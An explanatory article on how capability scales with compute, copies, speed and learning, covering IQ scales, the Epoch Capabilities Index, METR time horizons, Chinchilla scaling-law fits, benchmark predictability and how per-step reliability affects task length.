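# How Intelligence Scales with Compute, Parallel Copies, Faster Hardware and Learning

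## What it means for intelligence to scale, and how it is measured

The scaling of intelligence is how the capability of a mind or machine changes with its resources. These include the amount of computation, the system's design, the time it has to think, the number of copies at work, hardware speed, and teaching. Psychologists have studied parts of the subject in children and adults for more than a century. AI companies study it because they plan very large purchases of computing based partly on scaling laws. These are fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to compute, size or data.

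The two main questions are how added computation increases capability, and at what rate, and whether learning improves the ability to reason or only skill at what the learner practised. The second question matters to schools, and now also to developers of language models, who train them on large sets of practice problems. Answering either question requires a measure of capability, and the existing measures are less reliable than they appear in charts.

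### Computation, design and search

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Training compute is the total FLOP used to build a model, and inference compute is the FLOP the finished model uses to produce answers. Language models process text in tokens, which are pieces of text about three quarters of an English word long, and each additional token requires more inference compute. A model therefore uses far more inference compute when it writes ten pages of working before answering than when it answers immediately.

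What a system can achieve with a given number of FLOP depends on its architecture, its heuristics and how it optimises. Architecture is the fixed structure through which a system processes information, such as the layout of regions and connections in a brain or the stack of layers that each token passes through in a language model. A heuristic is a built-in or learned shortcut for choosing which possibilities to consider. For example, a strong chess player with perhaps thirty legal moves looks seriously at three of them. Optimisation is the search for settings or answers that score better on a goal. It happens during training, when a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, and during deliberation, when a person or a model tries several approaches and keeps the best. Good heuristics reduce the number of possibilities to search, so two systems with equal compute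 can differ a great deal in what they achieve.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways to exceed a human mind: speed, number and quality. A speed superintelligence does whatever a human intellect can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly smarter. Extra copies raise what engineers call throughput, the total output per second, while faster hardware can also reduce latency, the time a single chain of thought takes. A thousand copies of a mathematician can check a thousand separate lemmas in a day, but they finish a proof no sooner than one copy would if each step depends on the step before.

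Speed can be measured with a clock and number by counting, but there is no such simple measure of quality. People who try to quantify it have mostly borrowed from intelligence testing.

### What an IQ score is

IQ is a rank within a population. A test publisher gives the test to a large sample of people of the same age, puts their raw scores in order, and maps that order onto a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 115 is therefore better than about 84 per cent of that population, and 130 is better than about 98 per cent. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal because the publisher defined the scale that way, and nobody has observed that they represent the same amount of extra intelligence.

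An IQ score ranks a person within a population, so the size of the population limits how high a meaningful score can go. On the bell curve, about one person in a billion would score 190 or more, and only about one person alive would be expected to score 195 or more.

IQ can summarise a person's performance on different mental tests because scores on those tests correlate positively. Someone who does well on vocabulary tends to do well on mental rotation and number series. Psychologists call the statistical factor behind these correlations the general factor, or g. It describes how people differ, and may or may not come from a single mechanism in the brain. Within general ability, psychologists commonly distinguish fluid intelligence, which is reasoning on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is the use of acquired knowledge. A ten-year-old and a retired lawyer might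 score alike on a puzzle that is new to both but very differently on a test of general knowledge.

Near transfer is improvement on tasks that resemble the training, and far transfer is improvement on tasks that do not. A child who drills number series and then does better on new number series shows near transfer. If the same child also got better at unrelated reasoning, such as spotting flaws in a written argument, that would be far transfer. Only far transfer is good evidence that the drilling raised reasoning ability, because a higher score on the practised test could also come from getting better at that kind of problem alone.

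### One scale for many AI tests

AI researchers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Each benchmark tracks progress only for a short period. Every model scores near zero while the problems are too hard, and the best models score near the maximum soon after the problems become tractable. Many pairs of models also have no benchmark in common.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed a way round both difficulties. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI publishes and updates. It adapts item response theory, the statistics that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets one number for its capability. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope, and one formula ties them together:

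score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ, the sigmoid, is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the bracket is zero and the predicted score is 50 per cent. The slope sets how fast the score climbs on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks as an example. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so its predicted score is σ(0.21 × 4.6), or about 72 per cent, on ARC-AGI and σ(0.08 × 4.6), or about 59 per cent, on WeirdML. To go from 20 to 80 per cent, a model needs to gain about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. The steeper benchmark separates models of similar capability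 well, but only within a narrow range.

Two benchmarks can be compared even if no model has taken both, as long as other results link them. Suppose one model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another model has taken the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test give the models' relative capability, and their other scores can then be used to estimate how the easy and hard tests compare in difficulty. With enough of these links, a computer can search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues did this by least squares on 179 models and 38 benchmarks, after dropping models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They had 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-and-benchmark pairs.

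The fit does not determine the scale's zero or unit, so someone has to choose them. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling all of them while halving all the slopes. In the 2025 paper, the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense language understanding, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of that summer, scored 2.65 in its high setting, and the GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 1.60. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also now uses a Bayesian fit, which gives every model except those two anchors a range of plausible values. It drew on 41 benchmarks, according to a June 2026 copy of Epoch AI's *Overview*. Each refit can slightly shift the scores of old models.

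A single number per model predicts benchmark scores well enough for most purposes. On benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores, the predictions of Ho and colleagues had an average R² of 0.81, where 1 would mean a perfect match with the real scores. But the errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. A separate Epoch analysis that Ho and colleagues cite found that a second dimension accounts for much of what the general score misses. This dimension, named "Claudiness" because it is so typical of Claude models, combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

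Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some fields. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model that scores 160 in maths and 155 overall does as well on maths benchmarks as a model with a general score of 160 would be expected to, but less well on other benchmarks. Epoch rescales each field to match the general index, so these scores cannot be used to tell whether maths has improved faster than software engineering.

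Flaws in the underlying benchmarks also affect the index. Developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and scores vary with the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts. The newest and hardest tests have few good scores yet, and their difficulty may be overstated by the method, as Ho and colleagues suspect.

### Length of task as a measure

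You can't tell from an index value of 150 what a model can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure that is easier to interpret. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The original estimate for o3, an OpenAI model of early 2025, was around 110 minutes. The time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

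METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. The agent makes six independent attempts at every task. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, relating the agent's chance of success to the task's length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

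A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who will be slower than a colleague who knows the code. A task counts as long only if nobody could split it up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

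The horizon gives the abstract index a translation. Ho and colleagues took the models that appear in both datasets, fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60 per cent of them, and checked it on the remainder. The result was

time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85. Capability here is on the paper's scale, where GPT-5 has 2.65, and the answer comes out in minutes. For GPT-5 it is about 181 minutes, a third more than METR measured directly. The fit is better than most single benchmarks manage (the median R² among the 18 with enough data was 0.62), but individual models can sit well off the line.

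The same paper estimated that frontier capability had been rising by 0.55 units a year. The constant 4.58 cancels when comparing two dates, so a year's progress multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6. The horizon therefore doubles roughly every four months, which matches a footnote in the paper but not the main text, which gives five. The 95% interval on the yearly gain, 0.45 to 0.67 units, corresponds to multiplying the horizon by about 5 to 12 each year.

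When a capability trend is extrapolated, the exponential formula turns small forecasting errors into large differences in time horizon. Ho and colleagues extended the trend to October 2028, got a capability of about 4.4, and translated it into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Entering 4.4 directly into the formula gives about 11 weeks of continuous clock time. That six-week difference corresponds to about a tenth of a capability unit, which is well within the error of any such forecast.

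### The ceiling on the time horizon

METR can locate the 50 per cent crossing only if a model fails a fair number of tasks longer than its horizon. The strongest models now finish most of the longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR adopted in January 2026. Their curves cross 50 per cent near the edge of the data or beyond it, where the estimate depends on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, has a central estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours reported by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

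Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims for language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that talk of a broken chart is overdone. He points out that the suite runs out of hard enough tasks only when the threshold is 50% success, and that the same tasks are still hard enough to test models at 80% or 95%. He is right, and a business that wants reliable work should care more about the stricter thresholds. METR has replied to such criticism that the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend to the 50% one, and that a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be much more sensitive to a few broken ones. No one has directly measured the trend at high reliability, so it is inferred from the trend at lower reliability.

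METR published a replacement on 20 November 2026, presenting its latest evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some that are more open-ended. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did much worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks lift the sixteen-hour ceiling but are harder to grade, because the automatic checks that work for a repaired program don't work for a research plan.

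The human times behind the chart are also uncertain. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although some lengths rest on few successful human attempts and others on expert guesses. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried that uncertainty through the calculation, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's stronger professionals took the harder tasks, a bias the analysis did not test.

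Benchmark horizons may not match how agents perform on ordinary work, and there is now some direct evidence on this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks inside the company on their own. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Taken at face value, these figures mean that agents succeed half the time on tasks of a few hours, while the best benchmark horizons had passed sixteen hours.

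In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam concluded from the OpenAI data that the benchmark charts badly mislead. He added that the real-world horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. It seems hard to dispute that real-world horizons are shorter than benchmark ones, and METR had said to expect this, because its tasks are self-contained and cleanly specified and agents do worse on messier ones. The claim about growth is weaker, because it rests on a few months of one company's estimates of both task length and success, and the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled over the longer period from March.

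### Units, and "twice as intelligent"

The same progress looks like a fairly straight line on the Epoch index but curves sharply upward when measured as a time horizon. This is because, under the conversion formula, adding a fixed number of points to the index multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Both measures are valid, but a forecast's conclusion can depend on which one it uses.

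AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) describes a thought experiment in which software matches a person when it runs on hardware that costs as much as a person. If doubling the hardware more than doubles performance, a machine at twice the price outdoes two people, and one at 64 times the price could be almost incomparably better at thinking. Whether performance more than doubles depends on how it is measured. If each doubling of hardware adds 20 IQ points, 64 times the hardware adds 120 points. Returns measured in IQ therefore diminish, because each 20-point gain requires twice as much added hardware as the one before. Returns measured in discoveries could look very different. A mind 20 points above the smartest human might settle areas of science that thousands of researchers had puzzled over without success, in which case a single doubling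 of hardware would achieve what no proportional increase in the number of researchers had.

AI Impacts made up the figure of 20 points for illustration and did not claim that discovery behaves this way. The example also applies IQ outside its definition, because there is no population in which to rank a mind 20 points above the smartest person alive. Even so, diminishing returns on a test scale can coexist with proportional, or much more than proportional, returns in whatever one cares about. How the two are related is an empirical question.

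Epoch AI describes its index as linear, meaning that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. That equal spacing comes from the method's assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, as capability rises. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, under the formula, a rise from 50 to 73 per cent equals one unit of capability, and so does a rise from 73 to 88 per cent. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but space them differently.

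The time horizon is open to a similar doubt. William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed METR's results on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. It found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

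This matters most for claims that progress has sped up. METR's investigation of Anthropic in November 2026, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Changing the index's zero or unit would not affect that ratio, but stretching the upper part of the index relative to the lower part would make steady progress look like acceleration. Ho and colleagues also tested their detection method on simulated data that contained no acceleration, and it still reported one 38 per cent of the time on average. A speed-up on an index is a reason to look for other evidence, such as how quickly a company completes its experiments.

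Ratios of the scores themselves are harder to interpret, because they depend on the choice of scale. On the published index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which would make GPT-5 15 per cent "more capable". On the scale of the 2025 paper, the June 2024 version of Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 in its high setting scores 2.65, which would make GPT-5 46 per cent more capable. When those two scores are converted to time horizons, GPT-5's is 22 times as long. Only this last ratio refers to anything outside the scale, because zero minutes is a real zero. It compares the length of certain software tasks that the models complete with a 50 per cent success rate.

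"Twice as intelligent" therefore has no settled meaning, for people or for machines. An IQ of 140 does not represent twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70, and doubling an ECI score does not correspond to doubling anything. "More intelligent" is safer, since models mostly rank in the same order on different scales, even where the gaps between them differ. Multiples make sense only for quantities with a true zero. For example, a model can take half the time to reach the same answer, need half the training compute for the same score, or have twice the task horizon on a named suite at a stated success rate. None of these measures converts into the others at a fixed rate, so a forecast that moves from one to another needs evidence for the conversion it uses.

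## How training compute becomes capability

More training compute lowers a model's error at predicting text. Models with lower error usually score higher on benchmarks, and making fewer mistakes per step lets a model finish longer tasks. Researchers agree fairly well on how compute affects prediction error, but they disagree about whether anyone can forecast benchmark scores. The cleanest tests of reliability over many steps use artificial tasks.

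### From compute to prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a large collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. The loss measures the model's error as the average, over all tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. At a loss of 2.3, a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, because e^2.3 is about 10.

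The usual scaling law predicts the loss L from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible error, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable (nobody can be sure which word follows "She opened the"). A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training text. A and B set how large the penalties are, while the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

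*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives values for all five constants, fitted to 217 DeepMind training runs. With N in millions and D in billions, E is 1.905, A is 4.00, B is 1.05, α is 0.351 and β is 0.459. The table applies these values to three models, each with ten times the training compute of the one above it, split evenly between size and text.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
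|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 10 billion | 3 × 10^19 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 2.72 |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 3 × 10^20 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 2.42 |
| 5 billion | 100 billion | 3 × 10^21 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 2.23 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.30 and the second by 0.19. Each removes about 37 per cent of the remaining loss above E, so the returns diminish but never reach zero. The developer of the smallest model gets the full 0.30 only by increasing both parameters and text. Putting the whole tenfold increase into parameters would lower the loss by 0.25, and putting it all into text would lower it by 0.24. The last row is an extrapolation, since the fit is based only on runs below 10^21 FLOP.

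### How the formula has changed

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made scaling laws central to the field with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, and they advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. A developer who followed this advice with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text.

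Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the five-constant formula. They concluded that model size and training text should grow at the same rate, each by a factor of about 3.2 when compute grows tenfold. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the text. Chinchilla did better on most tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI with data to December 2025, gives Chinchilla a score of 111 and Gopher 104, although the uncertainty ranges for such old models overlap heavily.

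Hoffmann's team was right about the balance but published inaccurate constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points and got 0.348 for α, close to the published 0.339, but 0.366 for β instead of 0.285. The ideal model size grows as compute to the power β/(α + β), which is 0.454 with the published values. Each tenfold increase in compute would then require 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text. The corrected values give a power of 0.513, or 3.3 times the parameters and 3.1 times the text, which fits the team's own advice much better.

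The model sizes that Hoffmann's team reported don't match the standard way of counting parameters, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the choice of count barely changes the fitted constants. The choice of error to minimise matters slightly more. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, β is 0.459 for a fit to the loss itself and 0.443 for a fit to its logarithm.

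*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the original fitting method is still widely used. The method starts a search from each of 4,500 combinations of the five constants and keeps the best result. Even so, estimates of β from one set of experiments range from 0.285 to 0.459. A hundredfold increase in text would shrink the data penalty by a factor of 3.7 at the lowest estimate and 8.3 at the highest. Differences in E and B partly offset the differences in β, so the fits agree better within the range of the experiments than far outside it.

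### Why benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve

A benchmark usually marks an answer as right or wrong. As the loss falls, a model tends to give correct answers steadily more probability, but its score on a multiple-choice question changes only when the right answer becomes more probable than each wrong one. Questions also differ in difficulty. At low compute, a model can solve almost none of them. It then becomes able to solve many of medium difficulty over a fairly short range of compute, until only the hardest questions and any with faulty answer keys remain.

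Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, describe this curve with a formula that skips the loss altogether:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, corrected for guessing, C is training compute, and A and α vary by benchmark. The formula resembles the loss formula but omits E, on the assumption that a perfect score is possible.

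Steady progress can produce an S-shaped curve. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q. A model that starts at 1 per cent would then score 10, 32, 56, 75, 87 and 93 per cent after successive increases, with gains of 9, 22, 25, 19, 12 and 6 points. The first gain alone might suggest that compute hardly helps, and the next two might look like a breakthrough, even though −ln Q halves at every step.

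### Can benchmark scores be predicted in advance?

Krajewski's team at Apple tested the formula in 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions missed by 2.0 percentage points on average. The worst miss was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Predicting the loss first and then converting it into a score gave relative errors about three times as large, because mistakes in the first stage carried over into the second.

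*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that related loss to task performance. Only 18 of them (39 per cent) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, or was too noisy to show a clear trend.

Small changes in the set-up could also reverse a result. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, researchers reached opposite conclusions about which of two training datasets was better when they measured loss on web text and on computer code. On CommonsenseQA, performance moved up and down with scale in one research group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's.

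The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Lourie and colleagues counted a sudden S-shaped rise as hard to predict, while Krajewski and colleagues chose a formula that can fit one. Krajewski's team also used one training recipe throughout and a single mix of data for its main results. When they trained on general web text alone, scores on maths and code fell to chance. They fitted their curves only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy.

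That last choice is reasonable for planning a training run, but it leaves out the hardest case for a forecaster, a task on which models do not yet beat chance and so show no trend to extrapolate. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a compute threshold that differs from task to task. Their longest extrapolation, 6.7-fold, is also little more than a year of growth in frontier training compute at the rate estimated in 2025. OpenAI has reported a longer extrapolation, but only for one model on one kind of task. It predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of coding problems from models trained with up to a thousand times less compute.

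Most models are also trained further after learning to predict text, which makes their scores harder to predict from pre-training compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the best score to expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. It uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and, for each of six benchmarks, fits an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98 per cent of the scores. At 10^24 FLOP, the curves give 83 per cent on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and 42 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

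On four of the six benchmarks, curves fitted to older models also held for newer ones: the share of models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the target. Maths was the clearest exception. In a related fit, the score a 13-billion-parameter model could attain on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark rose from 3 per cent for the earliest models to 94 per cent for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, it rose from 15 to 52 per cent.

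This is decent evidence that limits on some benchmarks are stable over time, but weaker evidence that compute predicts scores. The researchers compared older and newer models only where their compute overlapped, so the test involved no extrapolation to larger budgets. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve.

### Compute and scores across 809 models

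Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked back at how much compute had mattered across the industry. Their data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they took the score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, and calculated training compute as 6 × N × D. They then fitted this equation:

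log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Converting a score y to its log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), turns the S-shaped curve into something close to a straight line. The period effect captures improvements in method that spread to everyone, the developer effect captures lasting advantages of particular companies, and the remainder captures whatever is specific to one model.

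Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. A model at 50 per cent would rise to about 69 per cent, one at 20 per cent to about 36, and one at 90 per cent to about 95. The 0.79 estimate has a standard error of 0.19, so the model at 50 per cent could plausibly rise to anywhere from 60 to 76 per cent.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in performance, while 47 per cent is specific to individual models. At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance to compute, based on splitting the best models' fitted scores into the contributions of compute and other factors. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2 per cent with about 10^23.9 FLOP, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 later scored 84.6 per cent with an estimated 10^27.6 FLOP. Compute accounts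 for 77 per cent of the earlier model's performance and 88 per cent of the later one's.

Training compute grew about 5,000-fold, or 3.7 powers of ten, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Each power of ten adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so the extra compute added 2.9, more than the total rise of 2.5. Better methods, both shared and proprietary, added another 1.0. The remainders subtracted 1.3, because Llama 2 70B scored better than the equation predicts for a Meta model with its compute, and GPT-4.5 scored worse than it predicts for an OpenAI model with its compute.

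The frontier result is less secure than the sample of 809 suggests. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the figure comes from outside estimates. If those estimates are too high, the calculation would overstate compute's contribution and offset the excess with a negative remainder for GPT-4.5, and the remainder is negative. When the researchers repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures came from that source, compute was still the main driver of frontier progress.

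The slope is also lower for large models. Among the ten major developers, models in the upper half by compute gained only 0.47 per tenfold increase in compute, against 1.10 for those in the lower half. At 0.47, the 5,000-fold growth would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5, or about two-thirds of the rise. Errors in the compute estimates for closed models could partly explain the lower slope, since noisy estimates tend to flatten a slope.

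The sample has other limits. Many of the 809 models are altered versions of the same originals, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Companies with more compute may also have better data and staff, and a fixed effect for each developer removes only the constant part of that advantage. The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which write long workings before they answer. When the researchers added the ten excluded models, frontier progress depended less on scale. Reasoning models have led the field since late 2024, so the 80 to 90 per cent figure describes an earlier period and shouldn't be applied to current models without new evidence.

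### The slope on a general index

MMLU-Pro is a single exam. To relate compute to general capability, Ho and colleagues used the equation

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability on their combined scale, F is its training compute, and b reflects the quality of its methods. They estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share data and methods and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168.

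Ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units on the paper's scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that anchor the published Epoch index, are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the index, so one unit equals about 24 points. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds roughly 9 points on the index, a little under half the gap between those two models.

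| Model family | k | Units per tenfold compute | Approximate index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 11 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 7 |

Each family has only four models, and Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why the newest family had the lowest slope. The slopes differ even more in Epoch AI's published index. Llama 2 70B scores 19 points above the 7-billion-parameter version, which Meta trained on the same amount of text and so with a tenth of the compute. Between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, the gain is about 7 points per tenfold increase in compute. The older models have very wide uncertainty ranges, and the index spaces weak models differently from the paper. But both sources give a smaller gain for the newer family, so 9 points may be too high for larger models.

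With this slope, training compute explains less of recent progress than Mertens and colleagues estimate. If training compute grows 4 to 5 times a year, a k of 0.168 implies a yearly gain of about 0.25 units. Frontier capability has been rising by 0.55 units a year, so compute would account for a little under half. Its share would be about 30 per cent with the lowest slope and 60 per cent with the highest, and better methods would account for the rest. Much of the gap between the two studies probably arises because Ho and colleagues include reasoning models.

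### How small gains in reliability lengthen tasks

Returns that shrink on a benchmark can still be large when a task has many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple case in which every step has the same chance p of success, steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is then p multiplied by itself H times. The length at which the success rate falls to s is

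H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99 per cent accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With 99.9 per cent accuracy, that length rises to about 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer because it cuts the error rate to a tenth. If the user wants success four times out of five, the lengths fall to about 22 and 223 steps, still a tenfold difference.

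Improving reliability at this level through compute alone takes a lot more compute. If accuracy per step followed the slope that Mertens and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro, ten times the compute would raise it from 99 per cent to about 99.5 and lengthen the task from 69 steps to about 150. Reaching 99.9 per cent would take about 850 times the original compute. This is only an illustration, because MMLU-Pro consists of exam questions, not steps in a task.

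Converting capability to time horizon gives a larger gain. The 0.39 capability units from ten times the compute would multiply the horizon by about 4, or by between 3 and 5.5 across the three Llama families. But Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion across models that differ in much more than compute, including how developers trained them to work as agents, so a model that is only larger might gain less.

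Sinha and colleagues also tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even for the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

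Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the model's input got longer and partly because of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was clean, but they still got worse when it contained errors. Even so, larger models lasted for more turns overall.

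Reasoning models did not have this problem. The Qwen3 models that reason before each answer were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers then measured how many additions models could complete in a single turn with at least 80 per cent success. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If errors are independent, that is about one error in 10,000 additions for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.

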